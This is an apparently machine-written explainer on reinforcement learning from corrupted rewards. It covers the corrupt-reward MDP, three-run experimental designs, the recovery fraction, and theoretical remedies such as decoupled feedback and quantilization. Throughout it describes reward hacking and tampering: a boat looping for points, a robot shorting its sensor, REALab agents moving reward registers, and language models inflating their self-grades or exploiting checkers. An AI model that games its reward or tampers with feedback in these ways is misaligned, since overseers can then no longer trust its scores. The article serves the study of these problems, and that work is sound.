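# Experimental designs for learning from a corrupted reward, and what each comparison isolates

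## What a corrupted reward is and which training runs are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. If the reward is a poor measure of what the designers want, training still increases it, but the behavior they want may not improve.

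The true reward is the score that reflects what the designers want. The observed reward, or proxy reward, is the score the agent trains on, and it is corrupted wherever it differs from the true reward. Researchers study this corruption in tasks where they can compute the true reward, hide it from the agent being tested, and afterwards measure how much of it the agent earned.

In reward hacking, an agent gains observed reward through behavior that does not serve the true reward, or that harms it. The standard example is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game that most people would take to be about finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the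 aim of finishing. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem its usual formal statement. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action, and a reward function Ṙ that gives the true reward Ṙ(s) in each state s. To this they add one component, a corruption function C. It takes a state and the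 true reward there and returns the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In a state without corruption, C returns the true reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, in the shower state and changes nothing in the other rooms. In the boat race, C raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. C can also describe a bug in the scoring program, a reward channel that the agent has taken over, or a supervisor's action that the agent misreads. C is fixed, and the agent does not know it.

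Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would. Regret does not include the observed reward.

Corruption differs from the noise that most reinforcement learning methods already tolerate, because its errors don't average out over repeated visits. Suppose that a state is worth 0.5 and that a sensor reads 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half. This noise is unbiased, meaning that the readings average out to the true value. Q-learning is a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Under unbiased noise, its estimates converge to the right values, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps, as Maity and Mitra (2025) recount in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. The robot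 in the shower, however, reads 1 on every visit, so more data only reinforces its wrong estimate.

The robot also cannot check the reading from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated value. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". They also prove that no agent can do reliably well without some assumption about the corruption, so a method for recovering the true reward needs either an assumption or extra data.

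Some papers use "corrupted reward" in another sense. Maity and Mitra study a learner that, with a fixed probability ε below one half, receives a number chosen by an adversary instead of the genuine reward. They prove that an error on the order of √ε is unavoidable. In their model, most readings for every state and action are still genuine, so an average that discards extreme values can use them, whereas a corrupt state in the model of Everitt and colleagues returns its false reward every time.

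### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

When a language model is trained, the reward often comes from a checker, which is a program or another model that scores each answer, usually as 1 or 0. A checker can err by rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or by not rewarding a right one (a false negative). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) adds a second distinction, which applies to both kinds of error and matters more for how training turns out.

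The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. In one setup, the checker accepts wrong answers to arithmetic problems with a probability of 20 percent. This noise is biased, since a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average instead of 0, but right answers still earn more. If the checker also rejects 10 percent of right answers, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still pushes toward right answers, but with a weaker signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) shows how to correct for such errors when the two rates are known. In this example, the learner would count each accepted answer as about 1.14 and each rejected answer as about −0.29, which restores the averages to exactly 1 and 0. The correction increases variance. The paper's bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2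 − 0.1)², about two here, and the correction breaks down as the sum of the two rates approaches one.

A systematic error depends on a property of the response or the task, so it recurs whenever that property does. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejects correct answers containing the marker that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If a model learns to write its answers without the marker, the rate of false negatives falls during training, whereas the rates under random error stay the same.

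Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, call a systematic false positive exploitable when the learner can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rewarded any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and their share of correct answers fell almost to zero. The targets in the lagoon are another error of this kind. A false positive that depends on a phrase the model never writes would be systematic but not exploitable.

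Everitt and colleagues define corruption as a fixed function of the state, so every error is systematic. This is one reason results about random flips and results about corrupt states can look contradictory when both are called noisy or corrupted reward.

### The three runs

A single training run on a corrupted reward cannot show how much harm the corruption did, because it does not show how well the same learner would have done without it. Experiments in this area therefore compare up to three runs. The corrupted-reward run trains an ordinary learner on the observed reward with no defense. The true-reward run, which many papers call the oracle, trains the same learner on the true reward. The recovery run receives only the observed reward, sometimes with extra data, and uses a method meant to restore the intended behavior. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption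 in Markov Decision Processes*, ran all three in small gridworlds, using the first two as baselines for their own method.

Two runs are matched if they share the same model, data, random seeds and training budget and differ in only one component. Researchers can answer a different question by comparing each matched pair.

The true-reward run and the corrupted-reward run differ only in the reward used for training. The difference between the true rewards they achieve shows how much the corruption hurts this learner on this task. If the difference is close to zero, either the corruption is harmless or the learner never found the flaw, and either way the task is useless for testing a defense.

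The recovery run and the corrupted-reward run receive the same observed reward but use different methods, so the difference in their performance is the benefit of the recovery method. A recovery run can also perform worse than the corrupted-reward run if the method discards good experience along with the bad.

The remaining loss is the difference between the true-reward run and the recovery run. It combines the effect of the corruption that the method failed to remove with the harm done by the method itself, such as slower learning. The method's benefit and the remaining loss add up to the total loss from the corruption, so any two of these three differences give the third.

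Matching runs takes some care when a method needs extra data. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested a method that screens new experience before the agent learns from it. The method forecasts how training would continue with and without the new experience, scores both outcomes by the agent's current estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method also needs a starting set of experience free of reward hacking. If only the recovery run had received that set, its lead over the corrupted-reward run could have come from the clean data rather than the screening. The researchers therefore gave every run the same starting data, pretrained weights and settings, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

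The appendix of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compares a learner trained on the true score of several Atari games with one trained on a reward model fitted to judgments about short stretches of play. On Breakout, the first reached 310 points and the second 85. But the first learner had the true reward at every step, while the feedback behind the reward model covered less than 1 percent of the second learner's experience. The appendix notes that the table "does not compare like with like". The gap of 225 points combines the effects of scarce feedback and errors in the learned reward, and these two runs cannot show how much each contributed.

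### Why every run needs both scores

The following numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of a task with an exploitable error.

| Run | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-reward run | 95 | 30 |
| Recovery run | 68 | 65 |
| True-reward run | 80 | 80 |

The corrupted-reward run looks like the best of the three on observed reward alone. Its true reward of 30 is poor, but a learner that had barely learned anything could also score 30. The observed reward of 95 shows that this run learned very well, but learned the wrong thing. If both scores were 30, the run would only have needed more training or a better algorithm. The recovery run's observed reward of 68 is far below the available 95, which fits a method that leaves corrupted reward uncollected.

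Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the difference between observed and true reward is no substitute for reporting both. If a checker adds 10 points to every answer, the difference is 10, but the checker still ranks all answers correctly and there is nothing to exploit. The difference also changes with the units of the observed reward. A growing difference can mean that the true reward is falling or only that it has stopped rising. In a case of the latter that Wahi cites, a revised prompt adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of outputs whose rationale the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but precision at finding actual defects did not change.

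Outside games and arithmetic, the true reward is itself an approximation. Researchers may use a second set of tests or expert review, which also have errors. Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to assume, without saying so, that it is always correct. Egashira and colleagues avoided the difficulty by choosing sums with decimal numbers, where an exact check is easy.

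### The recovery fraction

The three true-reward scores can be condensed into one number, the share of the cost of corruption that the method makes good:

recovery fraction = (recovery − corrupted) / (true − corrupted)

All the terms are measured in true reward. With the scores in the table above, the fraction is (65 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.7. A value of 0 means the method did no better than the undefended learner, and 1 means it matched the learner trained on the true reward. Because the fraction divides one difference in true reward by another, it does not depend on the reward's units or zero point, which makes it tempting to use for comparisons across tasks.

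*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a ratio of the same form, called "performance gap recovered". It measures how close a strong language model trained on a weak model's labels comes to the same strong model trained on correct labels. The floor in this ratio is the score of the weak model that supplied the labels, while the floor in the recovery fraction is the score of an undefended learner identical to the one under test, so a value of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in both.

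The fraction misleads when the denominator is small. If the true-reward run scores 80 and the corrupted-reward run 78, a recovery run at 81 has a fraction of 1.5 and one at 76 a fraction of −1, although a change of random seed could easily account for the whole difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models that has the same problem with its own ratios, adopts the sensible rule of reporting a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero. A negative denominator is worse. If the corrupted-reward run scores 75 and the true-reward run 70, a recovery run at 65 gets a fraction of 2, even though it is the lowest of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the corresponding ratio as invalid whenever the floor is above the ceiling.

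A true-reward run that has not converged distorts the fraction less visibly. The intended task is often harder to learn than the exploit, and in the gridworlds of Mancuso and colleagues the true-reward run needed many more episodes than the corrupted-reward run. If both runs get the same training budget, the true-reward run can therefore end before it converges, even when the budget is ample for the corrupted-reward run. If the true-reward run in the table had stopped at 50, before reaching 80, the same recovery run would have a fraction of 1.75, and the method would seem to do better than training on the true reward.

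Values above 1 can also be genuine. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. On some tasks, these agents did better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the human feedback was better shaped, meaning easier to learn from. Wang and colleagues sometimes got higher scores with their corrected noisy reward than with the true reward, and conjecture that the remaining noise made the agent explore more. In three of the four gridworlds of Opryshko and colleagues, the recovery run reached strong performance sooner than the oracle, perhaps because screening out disruptive experience early works as a kind of curriculum.

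The true-reward run shows how well one learner does with the true reward within one training budget, so its score is not a strict upper bound. The regret measure used by Everitt and colleagues instead compares an agent with the best possible policy. Researchers can compute that policy in a small gridworld and use it as a firmer reference point, but they usually cannot in larger tasks. In those tasks, a reader needs the three underlying scores, their spread over seeds, and the learning curve of the true-reward run to interpret a given fraction.

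## What theory says can be recovered from a corrupted reward

The three training runs have counterparts in theory. Everitt and colleagues define two agents that start with the same beliefs, expressed as probabilities, about which environment they are in, and update them as they explore. The RL agent corresponds to the corrupted-reward run and picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The CR agent (for "corrupt reward") is an idealized version of the recovery run and picks the policy with the highest expected true reward. It never sees the true reward, but treats the observed reward as evidence about it. If it concludes that the reading in the shower is probably false, it stays out of the shower.

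Regret compares both agents with an informed policy, which already knows the environment. A true-reward run still has to learn how the environment responds to its actions. Even if UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm, starts with the exact true reward function, the bound on its regret after t steps grows slightly faster than √t. Its average regret per step still shrinks to zero, and most of the results below concern such long-run averages. But an experiment stops after a fixed number of steps, so a true-reward run can end well below the informed policy, and so can a recovery method whose long-run average regret is zero.

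### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image. Take an environment with true reward Ṙ and corruption function C. Replace each true reward r by 1 − r, and replace C by a function that undoes this flip before applying the old corruption:

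C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror image is C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), the same as in the original environment. The transitions are also the same, so a policy receives the same observations in both environments and acts the same way. At every step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so over t steps its two returns add up to t.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns any policy can get in the original environment. The highest return in the mirror image is then t − m. A policy that earns G in the original has a regret of M − G there and of (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These two regrets add up to M − m for every policy, so the larger one is at least half of M − m. Choosing the environment where M − m is greatest proves the theorem, because that value of M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have.

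For example, suppose that the house robot has 100 steps to spend in the shower, which reads 1, or in the kitchen, which reads 0.6. In one environment, the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 0.6. In another, the shower is truly worth 1 and the kitchen 0.4, so the shower reading and the robot's preference for the shower are correct, but the kitchen reading is wrong. The robot's regret is 60 if it stays in the shower in the first environment or in the kitchen in the second. If it splits its time equally, its regret is 30 in both, and no strategy based on the readings can guarantee less.

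Longer training doesn't help, because the two environments never produce different data. A recovery method can succeed only if some assumption excludes the mirror-image environment, so every successful run tests an assumption as well as an algorithm. Success in a task where the experimenter built in the assumption is weak evidence that the method will work in tasks where it may not hold. If a run fails, either the algorithm is poor or the task violates the assumption.

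### The same limit for checkers

The theorem allows any corruption, which leaves open whether a mild restriction would remove the difficulty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models that learn from a checker's verdicts. It assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer, so its only errors are false positives. It also assumes that whoever monitors the training can see the complete record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the model's parameters and gradients.

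The record has the same probability distribution whether all accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so a monitor that relies on it raises the alarm equally often in both cases. Knowing that false positives exist does not show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can be guaranteed to make false positives rarer without making right answers rarer too. For any such adjustment, another assignment of right and wrong fits the record equally well but swaps the two groups. A person who reads a response can still spot a wrong sum by using knowledge of arithmetic, which the verdicts don't contain.

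The harm from a faulty checker also depends on the starting model. In simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of false positives among accepted answers. Correctness rose along with reward when the share was 10 percent, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell throughout at 50 percent. False positives contribute to the training gradient in proportion to their share, so their growth can reinforce itself. Two corrupted-reward runs with the same checker can therefore give opposite results if their starting models differ.

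### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next add assumptions that make the problem much easier. At most q of the risky states (those the designers have not made safe from corruption) are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. High rewards are plentiful: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have a true reward of at least 0.9, and so on. The mirror image is now usually impossible, because it would require far more than q corrupt states.

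But both agents can fail even when only two states are corrupt. Suppose five risky states have observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. After exploring them all, the CR agent settles on the state it expects to be best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. The agent would observe the same rewards if that state's true reward were 0.2 and the state observed at 0.2 had a true reward of 1. In that environment, the agent receives 0.2 per step from then on while the informed policy receives 1, a regret of 0.8 per step. With n risky states, the same construction gives a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred states with only two corrupt.

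In the worst case, a CR agent that distrusts high readings does no better, because whichever state it settles on could be the bad one. The only exceptions are agents with beliefs so uniform that no state ever stands out. But no policy does better than the CR agent's on average across the environments it considers possible, weighted by its own beliefs. The agent can do well if those beliefs are accurate, but if they are wrong, it may never be able to correct them from the observed rewards.

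### Feedback about a state from other states

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, the robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is good. They assume that a corrupt state can falsify any information the agent receives there, but not information about that state that the agent receives in a clean one.

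The table compares decoupled feedback with ordinary feedback for two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt. Each pair gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, and a dash marks a reward the agent cannot see.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
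| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other pair would mean that both states gave false readings, and at most one can. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would also require two false readings. The true rewards could still be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is.

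When more states observe the same reward, the agent can take a majority vote. If at most q states are corrupt, readings from more than 2q states always include a majority of correct ones, and the correct ones agree. For q = 2, five observing states are enough, since at least three must be right. A single reading from a state known to be safe also reveals the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that under either condition an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and that the same CR agent as before, now with better data, has long-run average regret that falls to zero.

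The proof uses a random walk, and its time bound is very loose. For 25 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states by the best route, the bound is about 330 billion steps. That is too many for practical training, so the proof guarantees eventual learning without giving a usable training budget.

Whether a real source of feedback meets the conditions depends on where the agent can consult it. Careful human evaluations in the laboratory can cover any state, and so can stories that describe actions and their outcomes. An agent that infers the reward by watching a person act is more limited because it sees only what the person does in its current surroundings. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where such an agent always misreads the person's action in one state. The agent cannot tell this error from a real preference for that state, so it stays there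 and incurs the maximum regret.

The vote also fails if the evaluators' judgment is wrong. If the people in the kitchen and the hall both wrongly believe that standing in the shower is useful, asking more people like them doesn't help. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are honest on some questions and biased on others, so the biased ones may be the majority on the questions that matter most. Suppose that two of five evaluators prefer answer A and three prefer answer B. If at most two can be biased, B is right. If three can be biased, either group could be the honest one, and the learner can't determine which by any method of combining the scores. The learner's total regret then grows in proportion to the number of such questions.

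The proposed solution is an occasional audit that reveals whether the chosen answer was good. The learner uses the audits to estimate which kinds of question each evaluator judges reliably. The part of the regret bound that depends on audits scales as 1/√p, where p is the probability of an audit, so auditing 1 percent of rounds instead of 4 percent doubles that part. In simulations where 80 percent of evaluators were adversarial, this method recovered the right answers, whereas taking the median score did worse than the naive baseline. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that knowing where the feedback is unreliable can also be enough, because the learner can then direct its queries to those cases.

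Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training of a language model. Their method computes a change to the model's parameters that would make the false positives found by audits less likely, removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate grows, and applies the rest. Because the checker accepts every right answer, whatever probability the correction takes from false positives goes to right answers. This guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the false positives the model produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward for them.

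One test of the method used a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2 percent. The result for a quarter is better than the theorem guarantees, probably because the false positives were so similar. All of them could come from copying the hint.

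### Quantilization and other limits on optimization

When no extra feedback is available, designers can make the agent optimize less. Everitt and colleagues analyze quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

Let |S| be the number of states and q the greatest number that can be corrupt. Since high rewards are plentiful, the list contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are on it and are truly worth 0. The agent then picks a clean state with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|), and that state is worth at least δ. Raising the threshold improves the clean states on the list but leaves fewer of them. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

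long-run average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

Suppose that 2 of 2,000 states, or 0.1 percent, are corrupt. The threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 63 states reach it. The chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3 percent, so the expected true reward is at least 0.94 and the regret at most 0.06. With the same numbers, the CR agent's worst-case regret is 0.9995. The 0.06 bound rises quickly as corruption spreads, to 0.19 if 1 percent of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 percent are.

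The quantilizing agent's randomness helps because a maximizing agent seeks out high readings, and corruption often makes readings high. Choosing actions at random may not help. If one action leads to a good clean state and a hundred lead to a corrupt one, an agent that occasionally tries a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent chooses among states, so the number of actions leading to each state doesn't affect its choice.

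The bound depends on the agent being able to stay in a rewarding state, which is rarely possible outside simple tasks. Everitt and colleagues also define a more general quantilizing agent, which samples from policies that get their reward from different states, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy, which they consider impractical. Quantilization loses some reward even without corruption, because the agent gives up the best state for one that reaches the threshold. In their gridworlds, quantilization earned far more true reward than Q-learning, though results varied widely between runs.

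*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about much more capable agents. The agent in its model knows its environment and maximizes a fixed observed reward based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, this leads to catastrophe unless the observed reward carries an impractically large amount of information about the true one. Random behavior is safe in the same model, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable outcomes. The danger comes from optimizing an imperfect reward too well, which is also the problem that quantilization addresses.

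Designers might instead look for an observed reward that is inaccurate but safe to maximize. Two rewards are "unhackable" if no change of policy increases one while reducing the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about such pairs that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022, and corrects the second. Under the first, if the agent can make every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. Under the second, if the agent has only a finite set of policies, a safe but inaccurate reward exists under a mild condition. However, the theorem doesn't give designers a way to find that reward without knowing the true one.

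### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

Mancuso and colleagues avoid both extra feedback and randomness by assuming that the true reward changes gradually between neighboring states, while corruption produces sudden jumps. The designers supply a distance between states, and the method rests on three assumptions:

1. At least one state is clean.
2. The true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them.
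3. Every corrupt state breaks this limit more severely, measured against the clean states alone, than any clean state does measured against all states.

One way to measure a state's severity is to add up, over all other states, the amount by which the difference in observed reward exceeds the distance between the two states. The following example is a corridor of five positions, one step apart, with a false reading at position 2.

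| Position | True reward | Observed reward | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The detection algorithm sorts the states by total violation, largest first. It then checks each state against those not yet marked as corrupt, marks it if any violation remains, and stops at the first state with none. Here it marks position 2, then stops at position 1, whose whole violation came from position 2. The third assumption guarantees that all corrupt states are sorted before all clean ones, and the second guarantees that the clean states show no violation once the corrupt ones are excluded.

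The agent then replaces the reward of each corrupt state with the lowest value that its clean neighbors allow. For position 2 this is 2, because position 1 is worth 3 and is one step away, and the other positions give the same limit. This estimate is below the true reward of 3. Mancuso and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the new rewards is also optimal under the true ones, provided that some truly optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. That policy has the same score under both sets of rewards, and no other policy scores higher under the new rewards than under the true ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their gridworlds, the method found the optimal policy even though every optimal route crossed a corrupt state.

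*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same kind of pessimism to rewards that the agent can never observe. Such problems have no guaranteed solution, so the aim is to find the policy that does best if every unobservable reward has its lowest possible value.

The main weakness of the spiky method is that designers must already know roughly how fast the true reward can change in order to set the distances. If the distances are too large, the method treats real corruption as normal variation, and if they are too small, it marks clean states as corrupt. A false reward that rises gradually over many states produces no violation, so the algorithm reports that nothing is corrupt. Learning during training requires a stronger form of the third assumption, which must hold along every path the agent might take.

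### Limits on the total amount of corruption

Other results assume a limit on the total amount of corruption during training, rather than on where it occurs. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses an action whose reward is a linear function of d features. An adversary sees each choice and can then alter the observed reward, by at most C in total. Over T rounds, the learner can keep its regret to the order of d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can avoid regret of order dC. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that some regret is similarly unavoidable when learning from comparisons. The proof again uses two environments with identical feedback, in this case comparisons no better than coin flips.

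These bounds do not solve the problem of the robot in the shower. If the shower is truly worth 0, each step the robot spends there adds 1 to the total corruption, so after T steps C can be as large as T, and the bound does not rule out the robot losing everything. A fixed limit on total corruption suits a temporary attack or fault better than a flaw that the agent can return to at will.

### Whether any feedback is secure

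Decoupled feedback works only if enough sources stay uncorrupted whatever the agent does. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) questions the usual premise that an agent's actions cannot corrupt its feedback, which it calls the "secure feedback assumption". Standard simulators build in this assumption by sending the reward through a separate channel. But a personal assistant trained on its user's ratings can influence those ratings by changing the user. If it encourages a dependence on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise.

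The formal model extends the corrupt reward Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and may also send a query. The reply it receives can be a reward, a demonstration or advice about an action, and the state of the world may have corrupted that reply.

REALab, the simulation platform built on this model, gives the agent feedback through physical objects called registers rather than a reward channel. A register is typically a pair of blocks whose separation along one axis represents a number. The platform writes a new value by moving one block relative to the original position of the other. If the agent pushes that block, it falsifies the current reading, and if it pushes the other, it falsifies every later reading as well.

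Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in a task where small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An agent trained on the registers' reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. An agent that imitated demonstrations left the blocks alone and collected apples, though less successfully than its demonstrator. A third agent chose each action for the immediate advice it would receive about that action's value. It collected apples until a block came within reach, then picked the block up. These qualitative observations from a companion study show that the type of feedback affects whether an agent tampers, even when all the feedback is equally exposed to tampering.

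The platform can measure the difference between the value written to a register and the value read back. An exploring agent may bump into a block by accident, so this difference does not prove that the agent had an incentive to tamper. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing both the corruption and the true reward with those of a baseline agent. They study only tampering, and assume that the feedback was accurate before the agent interfered with it. This excludes the boat race, where the score was a poor measure from the start. The corruption function of Everitt and colleagues covers both tampering and poor measures.

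They also point out that an agent that treats reward as evidence needs to know how likely each observed reward is for each possible true reward. Designers have to choose these probabilities in advance, because the agent can't learn them from data that never include the true reward. If the designers choose wrongly, the agent can still exploit the difference between its estimate and the true reward.

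A later study, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement yields strictly more reward than doing the task. Its experiments kept the self-evaluation process the same and varied whether the grades determined the reward. Language models inflated their own grades when their reward depended on them.

REALab is an incomplete test of tampering because its agents can finish every task without learning that the registers move. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

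## Gridworld experiments with three kinds of agent

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers can set the true reward of every cell and often work out the best route by hand, which makes gridworlds convenient for comparing a corrupted-reward run, a true-reward run and a recovery run. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used learners that were tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They are still useful as examples of experimental design, because on a board of 25 cells it is easy to see what remains unknown when one of the runs is missing.

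### The quantilization experiment of 2017

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a board of 25 cells. One cell was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal cells had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining cells were worth 0.1. The agent could stay where it was and the board never reset, so it could collect one cell's reward indefinitely.

Two ordinary learners were trained on the corrupted reward. One used Q-learning and took a random action 10 percent of the time. The other used softmax Q-learning, which gives every action some probability but favors those with a higher estimated value. The quantilizing agent chose its random cell with a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Each pair in the table gives the average observed reward per step, then the average true reward per step.

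| Agent | 1 goal cell | 2 goal cells | 4 goal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

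With four goal cells, Q-learning and the quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned almost the same observed reward, but Q-learning's true reward was 0.009 and the quantilizing agent's was 0.765. Q-learning found the corrupt cell and spent nearly all its time there. The quantilizing agent's published mean of 0.765 and standard deviation of 0.32 match what would result if 85 of 100 runs settled on a goal cell and 15 on the corrupt one, so a single run had roughly a 15 percent chance of earning almost nothing.

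With one goal cell, the same threshold gave a true reward of only 0.049. The guarantee assumes that high rewards are plentiful, which at a threshold of 0.8 means that at least a fifth of the cells, here five, reach the threshold. Four goal cells and the corrupt cell make exactly five, so a random pick among them is good four times out of five. With one goal cell, the assumption fails because only two cells reach the threshold, and one of them is corrupt.

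But the shortage of goal cells explains only part of the drop. An even choice between two cells would give an average true reward of 0.45. The threshold should not have mattered either, because every cell's observed reward is 0.1 or at least 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same cells. Yet with one goal cell the true reward ranged from 0.378 down to 0.049. Everitt and colleagues don't explain this, and the agent they ran may have differed from the one in their theorem.

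They also did not train a Q-learner on the true reward, so we don't know how much true reward Q-learning lost to the corruption. An agent that never left a goal cell would earn 0.9 per step, and relative to that score, quantilization with four goal cells has a recovery fraction of 0.85. But a Q-learner would earn less than 0.9, because its random actions sometimes move it off the goal cell. Judging by how often the Q-learner trained on the corrupted reward strayed from the corrupt cell, one trained on the true reward would have earned about 0.83, which raises the fraction to 0.92. The difference is small because the task is easy. In a harder task, the best possible score may be far above what the learner could reach.

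### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) published a set of nine environments that other researchers could reuse. Each has a visible reward, on which the agent trains, and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The two differ in five environments, and the table describes four of these. In most of the environments, the agent loses one point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

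| Environment | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction | Clockwise progress around the track, minus any counterclockwise movement |
| Tomato watering | Number of tomatoes that look watered, which is all of them if the agent puts a bucket over its head | Number of tomatoes that are watered |
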